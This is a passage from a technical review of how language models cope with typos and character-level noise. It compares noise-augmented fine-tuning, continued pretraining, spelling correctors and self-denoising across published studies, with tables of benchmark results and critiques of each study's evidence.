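|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.3 / 68.9 | 5.4 | 74.3 / 69.2 | 5.1 | 6% |
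| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 / 60.7 | 5.1 | 66.0 / 61.2 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 85.8 / 80.5 | 5.3 | 85.8 / 80.6 | 5.2 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.1 / 71.4 | 6.7 | 78.6 / 72.8 | 5.8 | 13% |

The gap between scores on clean and damaged instructions narrowed most for Llama-3.1-70B, but only by 13%, from 6.7 to 5.8 points. The model gained 1.4 points on damaged instructions and 0.5 on clean ones, so part of the gain has nothing to do with noise. Without worked examples in the prompt, its gap fell only from 6.2 to 5.9 points. For the other three models, the gains on damaged instructions are no larger than the variation between runs.

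On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, untuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored 66.7 on clean instructions and 54.9 on damaged ones when it reasoned step by step. Tuning on clean instructions left the clean score at 66.8 but lowered the damaged score to 50.6. With half the tuning instructions damaged, the damaged score was 54.8, so the noise prevented the loss from clean tuning but didn't make the model more robust than it was before tuning. When the models answered without reasoning, the one tuned on clean instructions did slightly better on both clean and damaged tests than the one tuned with half its instructions damaged.

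Part of the remaining gap is probably impossible to close, because some of the damage removes information. One BIG-Bench Hard question asks which sentence has the correct adjective order. Llama-3.1-70B, tuned on damaged instructions, still answered correctly when the question had lost its function words or contained *sntnc* for *sentence*. It failed when BERT had replaced *correct* with *following*, and when the words *sentence* and *order* were missing. "Which sentence has the following adjective order" is a different question, and training can't teach a model to recover the original from it. Misspellings usually leave the meaning recoverable, but they make up only a sixth of the damage and aren't scored separately, so the small reduction in the gap is weak evidence about typos alone.

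Alajrami and colleagues also damaged the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but those results are unusable. Every model's accuracy collapses when a quarter of the problems are damaged, then climbs nearly in proportion to that share as it rises to 100%. Scoring that counted every undamaged problem as wrong would produce this pattern, but they don't explain it.

### Much larger gains under heavy noise

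Tao and colleagues report that noise-augmented tuning raised accuracy by up to 19 points without lowering it on clean text. They tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on instructions after replacing random characters in some of the inputs. They compared each with a model tuned the same way on clean inputs. They tested the models on sorting news items into four topics (AG News) and classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). The table gives accuracy in per cent by the share of characters replaced in the test.

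| Model and test | Tuning | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SST-2 | clean | 91 | 88 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| | noisy | 91 | 89 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| 1.5B, AG News | clean | 67 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
| | noisy | 68 | 65 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | clean | 90 | 85 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| | noisy | 87 | 83 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
| 7B, AG News | clean | 76 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| | noisy | 72 | 73 | 73 | 71 | 66 |

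The headline result is real, but it comes from the best of four pairs. In the last two pairs, noisy tuning lowered accuracy on clean text by 3 and 4 points and also lowered it at every noise rate up to 20%. Tao and colleagues write that clean accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline, but this is true only of the first two pairs. Averaged over all four, noisy tuning lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised accuracy by half a point at 10% noise and by 10.5 points at 30%.

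There are at least three reasons why the gain at 30% is so much larger than any in Alajrami and colleagues' results. First, the text is noisier. Replacing 30% of characters changes about 83% of five-letter words (1 − 0.7⁵), far more than people mistype. Second, the tasks are easy and have few possible answers. A few recognisable words can be enough to tell a good review from a bad one, but not to answer an exam question. The 7-billion-parameter model tuned on clean text fell to 55% on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%, so it had lost almost all its accuracy above chance and had a lot to regain. Third, training and test used the same kind of noise. Alajrami and colleagues also matched them, but they spread the training over six kinds of damage, some of which can't be undone.

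The two studies' results differ much less at realistic error rates. Replacing even 5% of characters changes more than a fifth of five-letter words, and at that rate tuning on noisy text lowered accuracy in three of Tao and colleagues' four comparisons.

There is firmer evidence for a smaller gain at a realistic error rate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a fine-tuning recipe for classifiers with and without errors in half of the training items. The test condition, a mixture of errors at a 10% rate, was chosen in advance, and the results are averages over three training runs. Training with errors raised accuracy on noisy text by 1.6 points in Portuguese (95% interval 0.7 to 2.4) and by 0.8 in English (0.1 to 1.5). In Portuguese, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text, so the training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to errors. Accuracy on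 clean text didn't fall measurably in either language. The task is again narrow, but this is the best evidence that fine-tuning on noisy text can help with ordinary typing errors without lowering accuracy on clean text.

### Continued pretraining without learning to misspell

In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) found a way to train on raw misspelled text without teaching the model to misspell. They took ordinary web text and left half of the documents clean. For each of the others, they drew an error rate at random between 0 and 100% and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters in that share of the words. About a quarter of all words ended up with an error.

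The training then differs from ordinary next-token prediction in two ways. It skips damaged words as targets, so the model reads *landlrod* but never has to predict it. And for the undamaged words, the target is not simply the word that came next. It is the full set of probabilities that the original model assigns after reading the clean text. The quantity to minimise is

L = −(1/N) Σ_j Σ_v P_old(v | clean text before j) × log P_new(v | damaged text before j)

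where j runs over the N tokens that belong to undamaged words, and v over every token on the tokenizer's list. Suppose the original model reads "My landlord hasn't fixed the" and gives *heater* a probability of 20% and *roof* 15%. The new model reads "My landlrod hasn't fixed the" and trains towards the same 20% and 15%. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best the new model can do is to predict as though it had read the clean text.

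The researchers applied this to five base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so a single copy of the model can serve as both the original and the trained version. Training took 1,000 steps on about 64 million tokens, which is very little compared with pretraining. The table shows accuracy on AG News before and after training, with four worked examples in the prompt. In the damaged versions, about half the words contain an error. "Trained" errors are the four kinds used in training. "New" errors are a hyphen inside a word, a stray capital and a blanked-out letter. "Human" errors come from a published collection of people's misspellings.

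| Model | Clean | Trained errors | New errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66.4 → 67.2 | 47.5 → 53.3 | 39.4 → 41.9 | 48.3 → 52.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 71.1 → 70.6 | 64.4 → 66.9 | 59.6 → 60.1 | 63.8 → 65.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 72.2 → 73.0 | 73.4 → 75.9 | 74.4 → 75.4 | 69.2 → 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.2 → 86.7 | 84.3 → 86.6 | 83.7 → 85.1 | 82.6 → 84.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 83.3 → 83.8 | 78.5 → 82.1 | 78.2 → 81.3 | 77.6 → 80.7 |

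For Llama3-8B, the gap on the kinds of errors it was trained on fell from 4.8 to 1.7 points (65%), and the gap on human errors fell from 5.7 to 3.1 points (46%). Each figure comes from only 1,000 news items, so a single two-point difference could be chance. But accuracy on trained errors rose for all five models on both AG News and SST-2, which is unlikely to be chance.

The method also helped with summarisation, a harder task, but less consistently. When half the words in the articles contained errors, Mistral-7B's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary, rose from 24.5 to 28.2. Its score on clean articles fell from 28.5 to 28.2. Llama3-8B gained only 0.6 on damaged articles, and GPT2-XL got worse. These scores come from 200 articles.

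Kojima and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The results for Llama3-8B on AG News were as follows.

| Further training | Clean | Trained errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| Next-token prediction on clean text | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| Next-token prediction on damaged text | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| The same, but skipping damaged words as targets | 63.3 | 41.1 |
| Full method | 83.8 | 82.1 |

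Plain training on damaged text cut the model's accuracy to 4.3%. Guessing among four topics would give 25%, so the model had presumably stopped naming topics at all. The typos don't explain the whole drop, because plain training on clean text also lowered accuracy by 14 points. Kojima and colleagues suspect that their batches, the groups of documents processed in each step, were too small for stable training. Matching the original model's probabilities seems to have kept training stable and also taught the model to understand text despite errors, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Larger batches might make plain training on noisy text less harmful.

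Kojima and colleagues observe that the gains tend to shrink as models grow. They suggest that large models have already learned from typos on the web which word each misspelling stands for. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models on noisy text. Models whose most probable next token survived 10% character noise more than 60% of the time gained nothing from the training, while those whose token survived less than half the time gained 7 to 16 points. Alajrami and colleagues argue that larger models benefit more, but their evidence comes mostly from Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen-2.5-72B gained just 0.1 points on damaged MMLU instructions. Frontier models already cope with most typos, so they probably have less to gain than the models in these experiments, which have at most 72 billion parameters.

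### Does noise also improve clean scores?

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that it can, because noise acts as a regularizer, meaning something that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They cite a proof from 1995 by Chris Bishop, which concerns small random changes to numerical inputs. The idea is easiest to see with a single input x, a target y and a model f. Add to x a small random amount ε with mean zero and variance σ². Then f(x + ε) is roughly f(x) + ε f′(x), and the average squared error is approximately

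E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² f′(x)²

Training with noise amounts to minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on steepness, so it favours functions that change slowly around each example. Such functions often do better on new data.

A typo can break one token into several unrelated ones, so it is not a small change in this sense, and the proof does not apply to misspelled text. The claim therefore depends on experiments, which don't support it well.

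In Alajrami and colleagues' results, tuning on fully damaged instructions and tuning on clean ones are about evenly matched, based on my comparison of the four models on clean MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K.

 

Tuning on damaged instructions raised the clean score in four of these twelve comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three. The average change is +0.2 points, but it is about zero without Llama-3.1-8B's result on BIG-Bench Hard, which rose from 63.0 to 66.2. That score was erratic, at 66.0 with 25% of the instructions damaged, 62.7 with 50% and 62.9 with 75%. The damage seems to have had no bad side effects, since three of the four models gave more truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after tuning on fully damaged instructions.

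Kojima and colleagues' method also barely changed performance on clean text. Across six general English tests and five models, none of the thirty scores changed by more than 1.1 points, and the average change was almost exactly zero.

In one study, training coding models on altered instructions lowered their scores on unaltered ones. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision, on about 30,000 programming instructions. They altered the instructions with typing errors, swapped letters and random capitals, with synonyms and changed word endings, and with whole-sentence changes such as a different tense or a translation into another language and back. They tested the models on HumanEval, which requires writing short Python programs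 that pass a set of checks. The average percentages of problems solved across the six model versions were as follows.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 | 19.9 |
| On clean instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 4.6 |
| On altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 3.1 |

Compared with tuning on clean instructions, tuning on altered ones narrowed the gap between clean and altered scores by 33%, but two thirds of that came from a lower clean score. The average score rose half a point on altered instructions and fell a full point on clean ones, so the overall score improves only if more than about two thirds of instructions are altered. The half-point gain depends on one model, CodeLlama-7B at full precision, which gained 3.9 points. The average over the other five versions fell slightly. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, fell from 51.5 to 50.0 on clean instructions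 and from 45.2 to 42.4 on altered ones.

Ordinary tuning on clean instructions improved robustness far more than the noise did, raising the score on altered text by 20 points. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports a related result for correctly spelled text split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. Base models from the OLMo 2 and Llama-3.1 families could not write sensible replies to it. Their tuned versions did much better, and much of the improvement came from the first stage of tuning on requests and replies. A base model tends to continue a text in the same style, so odd input may lead it to produce odd output. Tuning on clean requests therefore seems to teach a model to answer despite strange input, though it sometimes widens the remaining gap between clean and altered scores, as it did for Qwen-2.5-7B on BIG-Bench Hard.

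Liu and colleagues got the best compromise between robustness and accuracy when they altered 50% to 70% of the instructions. Below 30%, the models gained little robustness, and at 90% or more, they lost more accuracy on clean instructions. Doubling the training set to about 60,000 examples made four of the six versions more robust, and tripling it mostly brought no further benefit. The pattern was not smooth, and the best share of altered instructions differed between models, so an engineer would have to find it by testing.

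### Errors that were not in the training data

Noise-augmented training is much more useful if it also helps with errors the model was not trained on, because nobody can list every error users will make. Kojima and colleagues' results suggest that it does, though the gain is a little under half as large. Across both classification tests and all five models, the trained errors had lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points and the new ones by 7.1. Training recovered 3.3 points on the trained errors and 1.4 on the new ones. On four tests with human misspellings, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points, although accuracy fell in three of twenty cases. Artificial errors are therefore a usable substitute for real ones, which are harder to collect.

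These new errors still resemble the trained ones, since both alter characters within a word. Liu and colleagues tested transfer between less similar kinds of change. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that StarCoderBase-1B solved. Each column is a version of the model tuned on one kind of instruction.

| Test instructions | Clean | Character errors | Word changes | Sentence changes | Mixture |
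|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character errors | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence changes | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Tuning on character errors raised the score on character errors by 1.3 points and lowered scores on everything else by 2 to 3 points. Tuning on the mixture did better, even on character errors, but lowered the score on clean instructions by about a point. These results come from one small model tested on 161 problems, each worth 0.6 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

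A finer test on the same model shows that the gap can narrow even when the model gets worse on both clean and misspelled instructions. After tuning on clean instructions, the model solved 21.3% of problems with clean instructions and 17.5% with typing errors. After tuning on typing errors alone, it solved 18.5% and 16.8%. The gap fell from 3.8 to 1.7 points, or by 55%. Liu and colleagues would count this as a success, because they judge robustness mainly by the drop relative to the clean score.

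Tao and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of errors is safer, in this case for the embedding models that assistants use to search documents. They trained one to give a sentence and its misspelled copy similar vectors. With 10% of characters replaced, the model kept 59% of its clean score, up from 52%, but it did slightly worse on clean text. Training on character errors helped only with character errors. Training on a mixture of character, keyboard and word errors helped just as much with those and preserved the model's tolerance of missing words.

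Tao and colleagues found that training language models further on text with dropped words reduced the effect of character noise on next-token probabilities as much as training on character noise did, with divergence falling from 0.30 to 0.17. This looks like complete transfer, but a low divergence does not mean that a model understands damaged text. A model that made the same prediction after every text would have a divergence of zero. Something similar happened when they fine-tuned only the last four layers on noisy text, which lowered the divergence but reduced task accuracy to nearly zero. Judging whether the training worked requires measuring task accuracy on both clean and damaged inputs.

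Training on changes to whole sentences had the least effect. Across Liu and colleagues' models, tuning on back-translated or tense-shifted instructions made no significant difference to robustness compared with tuning on clean instructions (p = 0.46), whereas tuning on character errors, word changes or a mixture did. A model can learn to restore a misspelled word to its one correct form, but a reworded sentence has no such form, so there is no single pattern of damage to learn to undo.

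## Correcting the text before the model reads it

Noise-augmented training changes the model, but developers can also leave the model alone and fix the message first, as a spell checker does. Correction means recovering the text the writer intended, so a good corrector turns *landlrod* into *landlord* but leaves clumsy phrasing and dialect such as "it be freezing" alone. Many engineers call this step normalization, though that term also covers replacing dialect forms with standard ones.

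### How a corrector chooses a word

Let x be the text someone typed and y a text they may have meant. The classic method picks the y with the highest value of

P(x | y) × P(y)

The first factor is the probability that someone who meant y would type x, and the second is the probability of y in its context. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to P(y | x), the probability that the writer meant y given that they typed x.

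Suppose the tenant types "My landlord hasn't fixed the heayer". With made-up but plausible probabilities, the calculation looks like this.

| Candidate | Probability of typing *heayer* | Probability in this context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| heater | 0.001 (*y* is next to *t*) | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| header | 0.00001 (*y* is far from *d*) | 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| heayer (no change) | 0.97 | 0.000000001 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

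*Heater* has by far the largest product, so the assistant receives the message the tenant meant to send. A language model trained or prompted to correct text doesn't calculate these products explicitly, but it has to make the same trade-off.

More context makes the second factor more useful. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*, describe a patient who typed four characters that make no sense together but sound almost like "early symptoms of stomach cancer". Their corrector found the right phrase only after they added "A patient asks:" before the text. On a set of such medical questions, this prefix raised the correction scores of three language models by 5 to 9 points. A corrector for an assistant should therefore see the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

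### How correction does damage

The same calculation can ruin a correct message by changing an unusual form that the writer meant to type. This is called over-correction. Suppose the tenant writes, "My lease says the 'tennant' pays for repairs. Does the misspelling matter?" The corrector changes *tennant* to *tenant* because *tennant* is rare and *tenant* fits the sentence well. The assistant then reads a question about a misspelling that is no longer there. Similarly, if the corrector changes the variable name *recieved_msg* in a programmer's question about code, the name no longer matches the program.

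Names are especially vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Xiaoming wants to go to Suzhou", where the writer meant a city in Anhui province. A more famous city in Jiangsu province has the same name in Roman letters, but its first character is different in Chinese script. After "Xiaoming wants to go to", the language model assigned the famous city a probability of 0.0039 and the one in Anhui 0.000003.

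Zhou and colleagues estimated the error probabilities from a small sample of text. A typed character was the intended one 96.2% of the time and a different one with the same pronunciation 2.3% of the time. If we ignore the difference in tone between the two names, keeping the typed city scores 0.962 × 0.000003, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Changing it scores 0.023 × 0.0039, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 30 times as high, so the corrector replaces the correct city with one in another province.

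To reduce such errors, they added a faithfulness term. Apart from a separate bonus for longer tokens, the score becomes

log P(y) + (1 + H) × log P(x | y)

where H measures how uncertain the language model is about the next token, from 0 (certain) to 1 (every token equally likely). Many destinations could follow "wants to go to", so H should be fairly high there, and the corrector gives more weight to what the person typed. At H = 1 the error probability counts twice. Keeping the typed city then scores 0.962² × 0.000003 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ and changing it scores 0.023² × 0.0039 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The right city wins, but only just, and with H below about 0.9 it would still lose.

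The term helps on average. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it made the corrector alter fewer correct sentences. The share fell from about 14% to 8% in learners' writing and from 25% to 14% in novels. In the novels, however, the share of wrong characters it repaired also fell, from 47% to 42%. In official documents, the share of correct sentences altered rose from 0.4% to 1.3%.

A false-alarm rate of 14% is high for an assistant. If one message in ten contains an error, the corrector alters nearly 13 good messages in every hundred and helps at most ten bad ones. Many of the changes to good messages will be harmless, but the harmful ones count against the corrector under the break-even rule.

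Prompting a language model to correct text can introduce many unnecessary changes. When Zhou and colleagues simply asked the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 to correct patients' questions, it changed 77.5% of the questions that had no errors. That fell to 4.4% with ten examples in the prompt and to 1.7% with their own method.

Developers can also tell a model what not to change. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) used a prompt instructing the model to make as few changes as possible and to keep proper names and words spelled correctly in another language. New words are harder to protect because nobody can list them in advance. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives the example of *agentic*, which spell checkers often flag.

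### An early defence against deliberate misspellings

Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested how well a corrector protects a text classifier against this. They went through the possible single-letter edits to a film review until one made the classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model, give the wrong answer. They left the first and last letters of each word unchanged because people can usually still read words edited this way.

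Their corrector was a small neural network that reads the first letter of each word, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, then uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. It recognised only 10,000 words, so they tried several ways of handling the rest. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
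|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random edits | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on edits that fooled the model | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Open-source spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Corrector, unknown words left alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Corrector, unknown words sent to a larger corrector | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Corrector, unknown words replaced with "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

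Correction worked far better than training on misspelled text. The last version closed 70% of the gap for single edits (from 44.5 to 13.3 points) and lowered accuracy on clean text by 2 points. It got more words wrong than the version with a larger corrector behind it (10.6% compared with 6.9%), but it was the best defence because turning every unknown word into "a" leaves an attacker with fewer different outcomes to try.

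That advantage matters much less for ordinary typists, who aren't searching for the most harmful typo. The loss of accuracy on clean text also depends on the task. When the classifier had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, replacing unknown words lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the corrector altered correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words alone didn't lower accuracy on clean text, and it gave 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 60.0% without a defence. These figures come from only 200 examples, but they suggest that an assistant's corrector should leave unknown words alone.

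### Asking the model to repair its own instructions

Modern language models can correct text themselves. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-denoising and compares it with other remedies. The researchers damaged the task instruction, a fixed sentence such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'", but not the texts to be classified.

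The researchers damaged the instructions either by changing letters or by replacing words with supposedly similar ones, so that "the given pair of sentences" can become "the made coupling of condemns". In both cases, a program searched for the version that lowered accuracy most, without changing the answer labels or common function words. The researchers tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Flan-T5 Large, an older and smaller Google model, using six instructions for each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), judging whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and classifying film reviews (SST-2).

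They compared these methods:

- Self-denoising: the model receives the damaged instruction with three examples of repairs and writes out a repaired version. It can repeat this up to five times, until nothing changes.
- Fine-tuned self-denoising: the same, after training on about 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts.
- Ensembling: the model writes five repairs with some randomness, answers with each, and the majority answer wins.
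- Representation alignment: training makes the model's internal state on a damaged instruction resemble its state on the clean one.
- Perplexity smoothing: a program replaces important words with others that make the instruction easier for a small language model to predict.

The table shows accuracy with clean instructions and the percentage of that accuracy lost when the instructions were damaged, averaged over both models and all three tasks. The last column shows how much of the average loss each method removed.

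| Method | Clean accuracy | Loss, changed letters | Loss, replaced words | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 7.7% | 17.4% | |
| Self-denoising | 80.0 | 1.6% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Repeated self-denoising | 80.0 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned, repeated self-denoising | 79.1 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59% |
| Ensembling | 80.0 | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33% |
| Representation alignment | 79.8 | 5.3% | 11.3% | 34% |
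| Perplexity smoothing | 79.3 | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16% |

For misspellings, a single plain repair is nearly the best method. It raises accuracy on text with changed letters from roughly 74 to 79 points, closing about 80% of the gap with clean text. When words are replaced, accuracy rises only from about 66 to 70 points, closing a quarter of the gap. Fine-tuning is better on average because it helps much more with replaced words, but it does worse with misspellings and lowers accuracy on clean text by a point. A single repair reduced the average loss from 19.2% to 12.2% for Llama 3, which had more to gain, and from 5.9% to 2.5% for Flan-T5.

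Perplexity smoothing probably fails because it uses only one of the two factors in the corrector's formula. It favors probable text, P(y), but omits P(x | y), the factor that keeps the text close to the original, so it over-corrects.

These results are good, but an assistant's task is harder. A developer writes a task instruction once and can proofread it, whereas users constantly send new messages. Agrawal and colleagues' prompt also lists words that the model must not change, such as the answer labels, and no such list exists for a tenant's question. Correction did very little harm to clean text, but this was measured on 18 ordinary instructions, which contain few names or unusual words for the model to damage. All three tasks also have only two possible answers.

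### Do language models already cope with errors?

Contrary to most of the studies above, *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) found that language models are quite robust to common errors and suggested that separate correction may no longer be needed.

Singh and colleagues added up to five kinds of error at once to film reviews and two sets of learners' sentences. They then compared each model's vectors for the damaged and clean texts using cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. For OpenAI's embedding model and for BERT, similarity stayed between 91% and 99% on the film reviews and the first set of learners' sentences, and between 79% and 93% on the second. Llama 3 scored only 5% to 11% on the second set, which the researchers attribute partly to the shortness of the texts.

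They also asked GPT-4 to correct 100 texts from each of two collections of learners' writing. Three annotators compared its corrections with human ones, and on average preferred GPT-4's 73% of the time in one collection and 68% in the other. In the second collection, the rate ranged from 57% to 87% depending on the annotator.

Neither result shows that typos leave a model's answers unchanged. BERT had some of the highest similarities, yet Pruthi and colleagues halved the accuracy of a BERT classifier by changing one letter. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Pruthi and colleagues had fine-tuned their BERT and chose the letter that would do the most harm, but two texts can clearly have similar vectors and still lead to different answers. Singh and colleagues also damaged texts by swapping words for their antonyms, and a vector that barely changes when *good* becomes *bad* doesn't reflect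 the change in meaning.

The annotators' preferences are better evidence that GPT-4 corrects well, but they don't show that it recovered what the writers meant. One learner wrote "New and new technology has been introduced to the society". A human corrector wrote "Newer and newer technology", while GPT-4 wrote "New technology", which reads well but loses the idea of continual change. In another sentence, GPT-4 translated *frigo* and *amianto* into "fridge" and "asbestos", although the prompt asked for conservative corrections. If someone asked an assistant what *amianto* means, the same correction would replace the word they were asking about.

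Correcting errors in a text when asked is a different task from answering a text that contains them. GPT-4 can therefore be a good corrector even though newer models still lose accuracy on misspelled questions, as GPT-5.4 does in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

### Does a capable assistant correct silently?

If a model can repair *landlrod* when asked, it may also do so while answering, in which case a separate correction step would add little. That step could even do harm, because a corrector passes on only one reading of an odd word, when the assistant could have considered several. If the corrector picks the wrong Suzhou, the assistant can't detect the mistake. Giving the assistant both the original and the corrected message would avoid this, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't test it.

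Their results show that models don't always correct errors internally. The same models that lost 7.7% of their accuracy with misspelled instructions lost only 1.6% when they wrote out a repair first. If they had already made the same repair internally, writing it out should have made no difference. The gain from Zhu and colleagues' repair step also suggests this.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports that a simple classifier can be trained to detect typos from a model's internal state. Given one misspelled and one clean question, the classifier ranked the misspelled one as more likely to contain typos 91% to 94% of the time, even for kinds of typo it had not seen in training. The model still answers misspelled questions less accurately, even though its internal state contains this information.

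Warning a model about typos doesn't reliably help either. On a Korean multiple-choice exam, a warning in the prompt changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, up or down. On clean mathematics problems, it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34% to 18%.

The argument against correcting text first is strongest for frontier models, because realistic typos may lower their scores by only a few points. A real corrector will recover only part of that loss and will damage some clean messages.

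### How accurate correctors are across languages

Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, compared correctors in nine languages. They fine-tuned eight language models with up to 9 billion parameters on about 5,000 sentences per language and tested traditional spell checkers on the same task. Their score combines precision P, the share of corrections that are right, and recall R, the share of errors the corrector fixes:

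F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This formula gives more weight to precision than to recall. A corrector with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 82, while one with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 64. That suits an assistant, because a wrong correction is usually worse than a missed one. The table shows the best score of each type.

| Language | Best traditional checker | Best fine-tuned language model |
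|---|---|---|
| Korean | 39.5 | 96.4 |
| Hindi | 11.0 | 93.3 |
| French | 47.0 | 87.2 |
| Vietnamese | 33.3 | 78.4 |
| Turkish | 44.2 | 75.5 |
| Indonesian | 37.7 | 75.1 |
| Sinhala | 36.9 | 62.3 |
| Azerbaijani | 23.7 | 59.7 |
| Bulgarian | 42.0 | 50.3 |

Language models perform best on every dataset, but the datasets differ in size, origin and kinds of error, so the table doesn't reliably show which languages are hardest to correct. The Hindi dataset, for instance, contains mostly grammatical errors.

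The scores also depend on training. When Gunathilake and colleagues only prompted Google's Gemma 2 to correct text in Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, it scored 4. After they trained it on about 510,000 sentences, it scored 83. But the trained model scored only 58 on newspaper text and 32 on social media posts, which are probably closest to what people type into an assistant.

Gunathilake and colleagues also tested whether correction helps with classifying the sentiment of Sinhala texts. A model trained and tested on uncorrected text had an F1 score of 0.78. Training on corrected text raised the score to 0.92 with the test set still uncorrected, and correcting the test set as well added only 0.01. Nearly all the gain therefore came from cleaner training data, although they write that correcting the test set alone raised the score by 14%. For an assistant that is already trained, the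 relevant figure is the gain of 0.01.

### Correction in front of an assistant

The Korean study directly tested a corrector placed in front of language models. It introduced typos into 5% to 25% of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions, ran KoGEC, a Korean grammar and spelling corrector from 2024, on the questions, and gave the results to four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for clean questions and for two of the five kinds of typo.

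| Model | Clean: without → with | Wrong letter: without → with | Swapped letters: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9 → 41.9 | 39.1 → 38.5 | 38.4 → 37.7 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2 → 47.2 | 43.7 → 42.7 | 41.4 → 41.9 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 → 49.5 | 46.2 → 45.0 | 46.2 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 → 50.4 | 46.8 → 46.3 | 46.4 → 45.7 |

Across five kinds of typo and four models, the corrector lowered accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons, by an average of about half a point. It did almost no harm to exam questions without typos. But on mathematics problems it produced empty or endlessly repeating text even when the question had no typos, so the researchers left it out of the mathematics comparison.

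KoGEC failed because its developers built it for other kinds of errors. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and a wrong letter often produces another valid syllable, which KoGEC tends to leave alone. When the text was more heavily damaged, KoGEC sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that left out part of the question. For example, it dropped the word "accounting" from "Which description of accounting information is incorrect?" The score of 96.4 for Korean in *LMSpell* comes from a different corrector and different errors, so it doesn't contradict this result. A stronger corrector might have helped here too.

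The researchers had more success with their typo detector, which they used to make the model reason step by step only on flagged questions. For A.X-3.1-Light, this raised accuracy on questions with swapped letters from 46.2% to 51.0%, while clean accuracy barely changed. This closed the gap between the two, but mainly because reasoning helps with any question and the clean ones were answered without it. Reasoning on every question raised clean accuracy to 57.1%. A fairer comparison is with reasoning on the same number of questions chosen at random. Among questions that all the models answered correctly when clean, the detector gained almost nothing over random choice at the lowest typo rate and 0.8 to 2.3 points at the highest. A detector like this could also decide when to run a corrector, so that most clean messages would skip correction, but it needs access to the model's internal state.

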